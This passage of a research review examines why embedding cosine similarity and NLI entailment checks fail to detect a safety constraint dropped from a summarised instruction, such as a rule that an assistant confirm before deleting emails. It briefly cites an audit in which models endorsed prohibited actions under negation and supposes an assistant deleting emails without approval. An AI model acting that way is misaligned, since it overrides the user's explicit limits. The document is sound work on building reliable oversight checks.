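The deletion row is the most relevant to a dropped safety constraint, and the detector performed at chance on it. The order of the rows also fits the toy model, in which replacing a clause with a similar one moves the vector less than deleting it. But the difference between deletion and negation is too small to be strong evidence. The two sets have only 56 damaging edits and 15 faithful rewrites between them, all of them short instructions, and the guard used a single encoder that also did badly on the matched test.

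### Numbers

Many constraints depend on a number, such as "delete at most 20 emails". *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested how well embeddings handle such constraints. Each of its 1,000 items has a question and two answers that differ only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the other gives her 5%. A model gets an item right if the correct answer has the higher cosine similarity with the question.

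The mean accuracy of 13 models was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. Models built on large language models averaged 0.56 and smaller encoders 0.51. Average accuracy was highest for decimals such as 0.8, at 0.62, and was at chance for four-digit whole numbers. NV-Embed-v2 had the best single result, 0.74 on the decimals, but scored 0.49 on the four-digit numbers.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to preserve numerical details, but a model could store "15", "20" and "5" perfectly and still fail their test. The question contains "over 15" and the correct answer contains "20", and cosine similarity doesn't measure whether one number is greater than another. The low accuracy shows that cosine similarity is a poor way to check a numerical condition, not that the number is missing from the vector.

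### Absent from the vector, or outweighed?

When a rule is dropped or reversed, a cosine of 0.999 between the two texts might mean that the embedding model has stored almost nothing about the rule, or that it has stored the rule but the rest of the text dominates the cosine. The second explanation is correct in the toy model, where subtracting t′ from t gives exactly u, the vector of the missing clause, however close the cosine is to 1.

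Cao tested the two explanations for negation in real models. A cosine is a sum with one contribution from each dimension of the vectors. For a text, its paraphrase and its negation, let vₖ be the contribution of dimension k to the cosine with the paraphrase, minus its contribution to the cosine with the negation. A dimension with a large positive vₖ helps to rank the paraphrase first. Cao averaged vₖ over training examples, divided by the largest average to get v̄ₖ, and gave each dimension the weight

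wₖ = exp(c · v̄ₖ) / Σ exp(c · v̄ᵢ)

where c controls how strongly the weights favour dimensions that respond to negation. Multiplying every vector by these weights changes nothing inside the embedding model, so any improvement has to come from information that the vectors already contained.

Eight embedding models averaged 59% on a test of choosing the true paraphrase from three candidates full of negations and opposites, where guessing gives 33%. With weights learned from only 200 examples, they averaged 74%. On the simpler STS Benchmark test, the weights raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point out of 100. The embeddings therefore already contained at least part of the information about negation, but other information outweighed it.

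Larger models have the same problem, to varying degrees. Cao also tested three embedding models built on large language models. The best, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, got 82% on the three-candidate test before reweighting and 87% after. But SFR-Embedding-2_R, also built on a model with 7 billion parameters, got only 59% before reweighting, no better than the average of the much smaller encoders. None of the large embedding models that Cao or Deng and colleagues tested is newer than 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

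*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that language models which often answer questions with negations incorrectly still contain components that process the negation correctly. Attention in the late layers promotes simple shortcuts that override these components, and accuracy rose a great deal when the researchers disabled that attention. One of the models was Mistral-7B, which is also the base of SFR-Embedding-2_R. The researchers studied answers rather than embeddings, so their results only suggest that something similar happens in embedding models.

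A model may also store information about the constraint in a form that points the wrong way. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space for image search. They split a query's vector into a part that the vectors of the named objects can account for and a remainder, which must contain the effect of words like "no". Then they multiplied the remainder by larger and larger factors.

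For queries such as "no dog", the first part dominated, and an image without the object outscored an image with it only about 12% of the time. Amplifying the remainder raised this to about 66%, so the negation was present but too weak. For "neither A nor B" queries, the remainder alone ranked an image that satisfied the query above one that didn't only 17% of the time. Amplifying it couldn't help, because it also favoured images that contained the objects. Comparing two texts could give different results from matching text with images, but these findings are a reason not to assume that reweighting will recover every kind of constraint.

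Some numerical details may be missing from the embedding. SONAR comes with a decoder that turns a vector back into a sentence. Kersting and colleagues added a little random noise to the vector of a sentence about regulatory costs and decoded it ten times. All ten results kept the main estimate of $29 million, but none kept its range of $7.7 to $87 million. Some gave "$77–$87 million" and others "$7.7 million to $8.7 million". Kersting and colleagues don't show a decoding without noise, so the noise may not have caused these errors. Either way, a range that is lost after such a small change to the vector has very little influence on cosine similarity.

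### What retraining gains and costs

If the right information is present but has too little weight, the obvious remedy is to train the model on examples where it matters. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) did this for negation in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*. They fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2 on tens of thousands of sentence pairs. Some pairs were paraphrases and others were contradictions, mostly made by negating a sentence or replacing a word with its opposite.

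They then damaged translations in various ways and measured how far the new model's score dropped. On their scale, replacing a translation with an unrelated one gives a sensitivity of about 1.

| Damage to the sentence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Adjective or adverb removed | 0.02 | 0.04 |
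| Prepositional phrase removed | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Name removed | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Training a model on reversed constraints evidently doesn't make it more sensitive to dropped ones. After training, the model's sensitivity to negation rose more than fourfold, and it also detected opposites better, but it still barely responded to changed numbers or removed phrases. The weak response to removed phrases makes sense because the training examples treated negated copies as bad matches but included few copies with something missing.

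The training also lowered the model's MTEB scores for retrieval, from 43.1 to 36.1, and clustering, from 43.7 to 38.5. Its classification score rose from 65.1 to 70.8, and the average over all tasks fell only slightly. A document that contradicts a search query is still on topic, so a model that places contradictory texts far apart may well miss relevant documents.

*Focus On Facts* reports a broader attempt, which used the altered copies as wrong candidates in the contrastive loss. This training raised the share of test triplets in which the model ranked the faithful rewrite first from 0.42% to 29.37%. The gap between the two cosines shifted in the rewrite's favor in 98.5% of triplets, and the mean cosine became higher for the rewrites (0.982) than for the altered copies (0.949). The altered copy still had the higher cosine in about 71% of triplets, so the rewrites' higher mean must come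 from a minority in which the rewrite's cosine was much higher.

The model may not have learned about facts at all. Every rewrite in the training data is long and elaborate and every altered copy is short, so the model could have learned partly to favour the style of the rewrites. Longer rewrites had no advantage over shorter ones, which is somewhat reassuring, but the model could still have learned to tell rewritten text from unrewritten text.

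The training hurt performance on tasks where one text contains only part of the other. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled for entailment, a simple classifier could tell entailed from contradicted sentences 87% of the time with the original model's vectors, but only 70% of the time with the vectors produced after training. On SummEval, the correlation between source–summary cosine similarity and expert ratings of relevance fell from 0.41 to 0.12, and the correlation with consistency also fell.

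Two summaries from SummEval show what went wrong. One, about the footballer Yoshinori Muto and Chelsea, had a perfect consistency rating, but its cosine similarity to the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45, apparently because it left out some of the article's details. The other mixed real names from an article about Liverpool with false claims about drug use. Experts rated it 2 out of 5, but its cosine similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.89.

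Penalizing missing facts is a poor way to catch a dropped safety constraint in a summary, because every summary has to leave things out. The embedding model doesn't distinguish a lost rule from a lost football statistic, so a low cosine similarity would mostly indicate that the text had been summarized.

### Are cosine values arbitrary?

A more basic objection is that cosine may not measure similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models with exact solutions. They showed that the cosines between learned vectors can be arbitrary, and that for some of these models the cosines aren't unique.

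Suppose a film recommender predicts how much a user will like a film by taking the dot product of their vectors. Two films have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the user has (3, 1), so the predictions are 4 and 2. The cosine between the films is 0. If we multiply the first number of each film vector by 3 and divide the first number of the user's vector by 3, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user becomes (1, 1). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. If we instead divide the films' first numbers by 3 and multiply the user's by 3, the cosine is −0.8. We can't tell from the data which cosine is right, because all three versions make the same predictions.

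In other linear models, the cosine similarities are unique but depend on regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. Steck and colleagues warn that deep networks combine several kinds of regularization, which may have similar unintended effects.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training on one measure and comparing with another. If a model keeps every vector at length 1 during training, we can no longer stretch one dimension and shrink it elsewhere without consequences. For vectors of length 1, cosine is also tied directly to ordinary distance:

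1 − cos(x, y) = ½ ‖x − y‖²

Ranking texts by cosine then gives the same order as ranking them by distance. According to the reply, the warning is still correct for models trained on plain dot products, such as the recommender above.

For text embeddings the reply is mostly convincing, since the contrastive loss given earlier uses cosines from the start, and stretching a dimension would change that loss. But a well-defined cosine can still be hard to interpret. Adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the loss unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The loss therefore depends only on differences between cosines, and training doesn't fix their general level. The additional training in *Focus On Facts* raised the mean cosine of contradictory SNLI pairs from 0.30 to 0.80, well above the 0.52 that entailed pairs averaged before that training.

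## What do entailment benchmarks measure?

An entailment benchmark is a set of text pairs that people have labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". An NLI model takes both texts as input and assigns a probability to each label, and its answer is the most probable label. The model's score is its accuracy, the share of pairs on which its answer matches the human label. Unlike a cosine, an NLI model's answer can be interpreted without a cut-off. But its meaning comes from the people who wrote and labeled the pairs, and a model can learn to match their labels without using the reasoning they used.

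### What a typical reader would infer

In logic, a premise entails a conclusion only if the conclusion is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. Entailment benchmarks instead use labels based on what a typical reader would infer. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). In one SNLI example, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport." All five annotators chose entailment, but the players might be boys, so a logician would call the pair neutral.

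Contradiction is also looser in these benchmarks than in logic. "The actor was helped by the judge" suggests that the actor didn't help the judge, but doesn't rule it out. As McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, this suggestion means "The actor helped the judge" could reasonably be labeled a contradiction.

The label can also depend on whether two texts are about the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. But if annotators always assumed a single event, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Bowman and colleagues avoided most of these problems by having both sentences describe the same photo.

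The looser standard is mostly an advantage for checking summaries, since readers act on what they infer. It is riskier for safety constraints because "most likely true" leaves room for exceptions, and people often impose a constraint to guard against an unlikely case.

### SNLI, MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI

About 2,500 crowd workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, divided almost evenly among the three labels. The sentences are concrete and short, averaging 14 words in the premises and 8 in the hypotheses.

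*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduces MultiNLI, a set of about 433,000 pairs made by nearly the same procedure from ten kinds of English, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and government documents. MultiNLI is much closer than SNLI to the language of constraints. Modal verbs such as "should" occur in 28% of its development pairs, compared with under 1% in SNLI, and negation occurs in 31%, compared with 5%.

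The SNLI examples below are the ones that workers saw in their instructions.

| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Two dogs are running through a field." → "There are animals outdoors." | "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" → "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11." |
| Neutral | (same premise) → "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | "I am a lacto-vegetarian." → "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." |
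| Contradiction | (same premise) → "The pets are sitting on a couch." | "Met my first girlfriend that way." → "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." |

To build *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked workers to write hypotheses that a model would label wrongly. Each worker saw a passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit them. If the model got the label right, the worker tried again. Other workers checked the pairs the model got wrong, to confirm that the writer hadn't made the mistake. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model with the new pairs and started again with new passages.

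Three rounds produced about 169,000 pairs. In one pair, the passage reports the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the hypothesis is that another individual "laid waste to" him. The correct label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral. In another, the passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The model labeled the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as entailment, although it contradicts the passage.

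ANLI's test sets contain only pairs that the model misclassified and that passed the human check. The model used in the first round therefore scores exactly 0% on that round's test set, and similar models also do badly. A low ANLI score partly reflects this selection, so it doesn't estimate how often a model makes mistakes on ordinary text.

### Correct answers without the premise

Whether the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from a caption depends on the caption. A model that reads only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than one that always gives the most common label, which is correct for about 34% of SNLI examples.

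In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI right and 52% to 54% of MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets about 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets. The network clearly beat guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it got 69%.

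The clues come from the crowd workers' habits. Workers could quickly write a false caption by adding "no" or "nobody", and a true one by making the original vaguer. For a caption that might be true, they often added a purpose or a cause. They may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions, which changed "dogs" to "animals" in the true example and ended the uncertain one with "to catch a stick". The word "cat" is also a sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

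Poliak and colleagues measure how much a word w gives away about a label l by

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

This is the share of hypotheses containing w that have the label l. If it is close to 1, the word alone is enough to predict the label. Most real clues are weaker. In MultiNLI, Williams and colleagues found that 48% of the development pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs. A model can still gain a lot by combining many weak clues.

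Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full NLI models relied on such clues by dividing the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI pairs from the same genres as its training data, it scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. The hard scores are far above chance, so the model used the premise. They are probably a better guide to its ability, because the clues in the hypothesis no longer help.

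These habits can cause false alarms when a model checks prohibitions. Suppose someone checks a summary by asking whether it entails "The assistant must not delete anything until the user confirms". The hypothesis contains a word that is associated with contradiction in MultiNLI, so a model that has learned the association may label the rule as contradicted even when the summary includes it. A false alarm is less dangerous than a missed rule, but people tend to ignore a check that raises many false alarms.

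### Word overlap

Another shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. In the MultiNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 such pairs where this gives the right answer and 261 where it doesn't. The shortcut is right 89% of the time, so training on these pairs puts little pressure on a model to learn anything subtler.

Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". The researchers tested four models trained on MultiNLI, the strongest of which, BERT, had scored 84% on that benchmark. All four were almost always right when the correct answer was entailment. When it wasn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing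 would give 50%.

The results for conditional sentences are the most relevant to a safety constraint:

| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The doctor resigned. | 49% |
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 0% |

Version (d) of the inbox instruction lost its condition in the same way as the pair in the lower row, so a model that makes BERT's mistake would always label it as entailed.

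People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether or not the right answer was entailment, so their mistakes don't seem to come from the same shortcut.

The models could do much better with the right training data. After the researchers added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, about 8% of the size of the MultiNLI training set, most of the models did very well on new pairs from the same templates. When some kinds of pair were missing from the added data, BERT handled some of them well but scored 0% on others, such as entailed sentences with a passive premise.

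Ordinary benchmark data contains few pairs that could teach a model what can safely be cut from a sentence. Williams and colleagues report that only 2.5% of SNLI hypotheses and 0.9% of MultiNLI hypotheses are just the premise with something deleted. Summaries made by shortening a text are full of such pairs. In SNLI, a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise also gives a model a strong clue that it is entailed. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses are like this, compared with 0.2% of the others.

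### Negation

A model can keep the overlap shortcut and still handle many of the exceptions by checking for negation. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples in MultiNLI, the premise has a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to answer "contradiction" whenever this pattern appears. That works for a reversed rule, but a model that reacts to any "not" will give the wrong answer when the negation belongs to another part of the sentence.

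Nie and colleagues ran their models on stress tests, which check whether accuracy holds up under particular difficulties. The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to MultiNLI hypotheses, which doesn't change the correct label. RoBERTa, one of the strongest models of the time, got 91% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs but only 66% to 67% on this test, and 62% on a companion test for negation. Nie and colleagues say training on ANLI was particularly useful in several areas, including negation, but RoBERTa's accuracy on the negation test was already 61.9% without the ANLI data.

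### How newer models do

These results come from models that are now very old. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six large language models from the Llama and Mistral families on the same benchmarks. The models did poorly without examples, but a single solved example in the prompt helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at about ten examples. The best models then scored 80% to 90% on some of the benchmarks. None exceeded 70% on the third and hardest round of ANLI, where RoBERTa had scored 44% in 2019. The researchers also checked whether seeing the test pairs during training had affected the models' scores, and found virtually no effect.

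A 70% limit in 2024 doesn't imply the same limit today. All six were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and much stronger models have come out since.

Research from 2026 suggests that negation is still a weak point, at least for open models. Zhou and colleagues had six open-weight models complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" by choosing between two words. The models chose correctly for 92% to 97% of the sentences without a negation, but only 45% to 58% of those with one, where guessing would give 50%. Completing a sentence is a different task from NLI, and some of the models were small, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the results don't carry over directly to a strong model that reasons before it answers.

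Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested something closer to entailment in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They asked 29 models whether conclusions with words like "probably", "might" and "must" follow from a premise. One question, for example, was whether someone who is probably going to be at a party might be at the party. Many models mostly answered "yes", or mostly "no", whatever the question, so the researchers scored each model by its weaker side:

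competence floor = min(accuracy where "yes" is correct, accuracy where "no" is correct)

A model that tends to answer "yes" will look competent on a test that contains mostly entailed pairs. On a balanced test, a model that always answers "yes" has an average accuracy of 50% but a floor of 0, while tossing a coin gives a floor of about 50%. Only nine of the 29 models in the study did better than chance. Rewording a question's negation without changing its meaning, for instance from "incorrect" to "not correct", shifted accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. Most of the models were open-weight, and the few closed ones included a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the study is better evidence about the scoring of entailment tests than about the best current models.

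### When annotators disagree

High accuracy on a benchmark also depends on each pair having a correct label. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of SNLI, which gave five labels per pair, including the writer's. At least three of the five agreed on 98% of these pairs, and their choice became the official label. But all five agreed on only 58% of the pairs, and the figure for MultiNLI is almost the same. For the vegetarian pair in the table above, the official label is neutral, but one annotator thought that being a lacto-vegetarian entails liking cheese too much to give up dairy.

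Agreement also differed by label, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. This is a problem for detecting omissions, because when a summary leaves out the confirmation rule, the correct label is "neutral", the one people agree on least.

With five labels per pair, one dissenting vote could be a slip. A later dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels per pair for more than 1,500 pairs each from SNLI and MultiNLI, which makes it possible to tell slips from real differences in interpretation. Madaan and colleagues used it to examine 40 MultiNLI answers from the largest Llama model that had been scored as errors. All 40 pairs left some room for interpretation. For one pair about Cuba, 31 of the 100 annotators had chosen the same label as the model. For another, the model had agreed with the majority of the annotators, and the official label differed from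 theirs.

Madaan and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), to support the view that such disagreement often means a pair has no single correct label. When a model scores 90%, then, some of the answers marked wrong are reasonable, and many people would reject some of those marked right.

For a safety constraint, the annotators who disagree with the majority label may matter more than the label itself. Suppose a summary of the inbox instruction includes "Show the user a list of emails to delete" but leaves out the confirmation rule. Many readers would infer that the assistant must wait for approval, since there is little other reason to show a list. Others would point out that the assistant could follow this sentence and still delete the emails a second after showing the list. If 70 out of 100 people chose entailment, the benchmark would record only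 "entailment", even though the other 30 might have deleted the emails without approval.

An evaluator could use the model's probabilities instead of its top label, and treat an entailment probability of 0.7 as a warning. This would work well if the probabilities matched how people divide among the labels. Madaan and colleagues found that larger models came closer than smaller ones to the human distribution of labels, but even the best were much further from it than two groups of people were from each other.

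### Instructions are neither true nor false

Everything so far has assumed that the premise and the hypothesis can be true. An instruction such as "Don't delete anything until I confirm" can't be, which leads to what philosophers call Jørgensen's dilemma. If an inference is valid only when true premises guarantee a true conclusion, nothing can follow from an instruction. Yet "Keep this email" clearly follows from "Keep all invoices" and "This email is an invoice". Either validity depends on more than truth, or this sensible inference isn't valid.

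The benchmarks mostly avoid the problem by using descriptions. Williams and colleagues told MultiNLI workers that the text would describe a situation or event, and asked them for sentences that were correct or incorrect about it. Their definition of entailment is slightly wider, covering hypotheses that are "true or appropriate" whenever the premise is true, but it still requires a true premise. ANLI comes a little closer to instructions because some passages in its third round are from the how-to site WikiHow. Even there, workers judged whether a hypothesis was correct, not whether someone who followed it would be following the passage's instructions.

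To test an instruction for entailment, people usually restate it as a claim, such as "The assistant must not delete anything until the user confirms." This loses the difference between giving an order and reporting one. A summary might include the sentence "Early on, the user said that nothing should be deleted until she confirmed." A typical reader would probably accept that this entails the claim. But an assistant could treat the sentence as a report of a past rule that may no longer apply, and the entailment label wouldn't show the difference.

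The word "must" is also ambiguous. In the test by Hasan and colleagues, "Savir must be at the party" expresses certainty, so it follows that he is probably there. "The assistant must ask first" expresses an obligation, and it doesn't follow that the assistant will probably ask. "May" is ambiguous in a similar way, since "The assistant may delete the newsletters" can give permission or warn of a risk. The count of modal verbs in MultiNLI doesn't separate these uses, so its 28% is only an upper limit on the share of pairs in which a modal verb expresses permission or obligation.

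Adding "or" also affects obligations differently from statements of fact. "The assistant keeps the invoices" entails "The assistant keeps the invoices or deletes them". For the restated rule, the same step leads from "The assistant must keep the invoices" to "The assistant must keep the invoices or delete them", which sounds as if the assistant may do either. Hardly any reader would accept that step, so the benchmarks' reliance on typical readers is a strength here.

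Hasan and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun of how models respond to negation in ethical decisions. Open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. The audit did not test entailment, but a model that treats "should not" as "should" in one task may be unreliable at checking whether a summary has preserved a prohibition.

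Dropping an exception makes a rule stricter. Suppose a summary shortens the confirmation rule to "The assistant must not delete anything." A ban on all deletion includes a ban on deletion before the user confirms, so the summary logically entails the original rule and passes a reverse entailment test. But the user can no longer allow deletions, and the assistant may refuse to delete anything even after she confirms. The forward test catches this error, because the original rule doesn't forbid deletion after confirmation. A model that relies on word overlap would miss it, though, because every word of the shortened rule also occurs in the original.

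## Why can a summary pass an entailment check after losing a constraint?

Researchers adopted NLI to detect made-up claims in summaries. A forward entailment check therefore tests only what a summary states, so even a perfect NLI model would not flag a missing constraint.

### How entailment became a test of summaries

By 2019, neural networks could write fluent news summaries, but they often made errors. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, had crowd workers check 100 summaries from each of three systems. The workers found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of the summaries. The researchers proposed that a source should entail everything in its summary. Under this rule, even a neutral sentence counts as an error, because it adds something the source doesn't contain.

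They then tested whether an NLI model could pick the best of several candidate summaries. The model compares each summary sentence with every source sentence and keeps the highest entailment probability. The summary's score is the average of these maxima:

σ(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ max_d N(d, sⱼ)

Here n is the number of summary sentences, and N(d, sⱼ) is the probability that source sentence d entails summary sentence sⱼ. In a test on 107 articles that had both correct and incorrect candidate summaries, the summarizer's first choice was incorrect 42% of the time, and choosing with the best NLI model cut this to 28%. But when the researchers used a weaker NLI model on new articles, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%.

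In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model called FactCC to check whether summaries are factually consistent with their source articles. They trained it on sentences from news articles, some paraphrased and others altered by swapping names, numbers or pronouns or by adding or removing a negation. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on summary sentences that people had labeled, while a similar model trained on MultiNLI reached only 52%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent cases, so guessing gives 50%.

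None of FactCC's altered examples is a summary with a statement missing. Part of the training also taught the model to overlook missing words, because the researchers prepared it for clumsy text by randomly duplicating or removing words in the training sentences without changing the labels. Removing "was" is harmless, but removing "not" or "if" can change the meaning of the sentence.

*SummaC* returned to the formula above with better NLI models. In its main example, a model given the whole article and the whole summary produced an entailment probability of 0.91, although the summary's last sentence had no support. When the model compared single sentences instead, that last sentence scored at most 0.04 against any sentence in the article. Splitting the texts this way raised balanced accuracy across six datasets from 56% to 70% for a model trained only on MultiNLI. A model also trained on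 Wikipedia revisions scored 72% with or without splitting, so splitting mainly seems to help models trained on short texts. A second version of SummaC learns to combine all the scores for a summary sentence instead of taking the highest. It reached 74%, but it still averages over the summary's sentences.

*TRUE* (2022) compared 12 measures on 11 datasets, including summaries, dialogue and fact checking. A large NLI model had an average AUROC of 0.815, and the simple version of SummaC had 0.814. Q², which generates questions from the summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers, averaged 0.807. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, averaged 0.714. Entailment was clearly better than token-embedding similarity at finding unsupported claims. But Q², like the NLI models, misses content that the summary has left out, because it generates no questions about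 that content.

Later work made the checkers smaller and cheaper. AlignScore, from 2023, has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that AlignScore had a balanced accuracy of 70.4% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, got 74.7% at less than a four-hundredth of GPT-4's cost.

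MiniCheck's training data is designed so that omitting facts from a supported claim doesn't make it unsupported. A language model splits a claim into separate facts, and if a document supports the whole claim, every non-empty combination of those facts gets the label "supported". A claim with four facts has 15 such combinations, and 14 of them leave out at least one fact. Missing information produces "unsupported" examples only when it is missing from the document. These labels are sensible for a model that detects unsupported claims.

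### Which checkers lead now?

No single ranking settles which model checks texts best. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Facuality* puts Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of MiniCheck, first. Its developer, Bespoke Labs, reports a score of 77.4% in *Bespoke MiniCheck*. The leaderboard's commentary calls Llama-3.1-405B the strongest open model available for commercial use, so the leaderboard is well out of date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) is more recent and includes a grounding test, but it ranks models by the answers they write rather than by how well they check other texts.

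Some newer evidence suggests that NLI is still useful alongside language models. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of factual errors to answers and measured how steadily each checker's score fell. In one pipeline, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model split each answer into statements and an NLI model classified them. The pipeline's scores had a Kendall correlation of −0.96 with the number of errors, where −1 would be a perfectly consistent decline. LLM judges, which are language models prompted to evaluate a text, generally did worse. But the study only added errors and didn't remove true statements, so its results don't show whether a checker can find omissions.

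LLM judges usually make the same check as the NLI models. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, told ChatGPT that consistency means "all information in the summary is supported by the article". A judge that follows this instruction has to approve the version of the inbox instruction that drops the confirmation rule. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a more careful procedure, in which the model breaks the summary into atomic facts and then checks each one. A fact that appears only in the source is therefore never checked.

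### Why deletion can't fail the test

We can prove that this limit doesn't depend on the model. Let D be the source, and let S be a summary consisting of statements s₁, …, sₙ. S is true when all of its statements are true, and D entails S if S is true in every situation where D is true. Suppose D entails S. Delete any one statement from S and call the remaining summary S′.

1. Take any situation in which D is true.
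2. Since D entails S, all of s₁ to sₙ are true in that situation.
3. Every statement in S′ is one of these, so S′ is true as well.

Therefore D entails S′. The same argument holds each time we delete another statement, until the summary is empty. An empty summary contains no false statements, so it also passes.

NLI's usual definition rules out an empty hypothesis, and an empty summary would make the averaging formula divide by zero. Excluding empty summaries makes little difference, though, because "The user gave the assistant an instruction about email" passes while leaving out all four sentences of the original.

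The argument also holds for NLI's looser standard, which we can express with probabilities:

P(S | D) = P(S′ and sₙ | D) ≤ P(S′ | D)

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that S′, the summary without its last statement, is right, and 80% sure of the last statement if S′ is right. The reader should then be 72% sure of the full summary, and deleting the last statement raises this to 90%. A real NLI model's probabilities don't always obey the inequality, so it might give the shorter summary a lower score, but that would be an error rather than a way of detecting omissions.

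The proof assumes that the statements are independent, that is, that each one has the same meaning with or without the others. The confirmation rule in the inbox instruction is independent because removing it doesn't change the meaning of the other three sentences, which are a request for suggestions, a list of some candidates and a protection for the invoices.

### How deletion can raise the score

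SummaC averages the scores of a summary's sentences, so losing a constraint can improve the summary's score. Suppose, for illustration, that a summary has four sentences, the last of which states a constraint, and that they score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.60 against the source sentences that best support them. The mean is 3.37/4 = 0.84. Without the constraint, it is 2.77/3 = 0.92. If the passing score is 0.9, the complete summary fails and the one without the constraint passes.

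In general, deleting a sentence with score m from a summary of n sentences changes the mean by

(mean − m) / (n − 1)

so deleting any sentence that scores below the average raises the score. *SUMMAC* has an example of this working as intended: when the unsupported third sentence is removed, the summary's score rises from 0.67 to 0.985. But the formula treats an accurate constraint with a low score in the same way as an invention.

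An accurate constraint can get a low score if the summary words it very differently from the source, or if the NLI model handles its negation badly. This can also happen if the constraint combines information from two source sentences and neither entails it alone.

*TRUE* suggests taking the minimum sentence score instead of the average, because the average can stay high when one sentence among many is bad. This would help catch invented claims, but it would also reject more sound summaries. It wouldn't help catch omissions, because deleting a sentence can never lower the minimum.

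| Summary | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Constraint (0.60) deleted | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Best-supported sentence (0.95) deleted | 0.81 | 0.60 |

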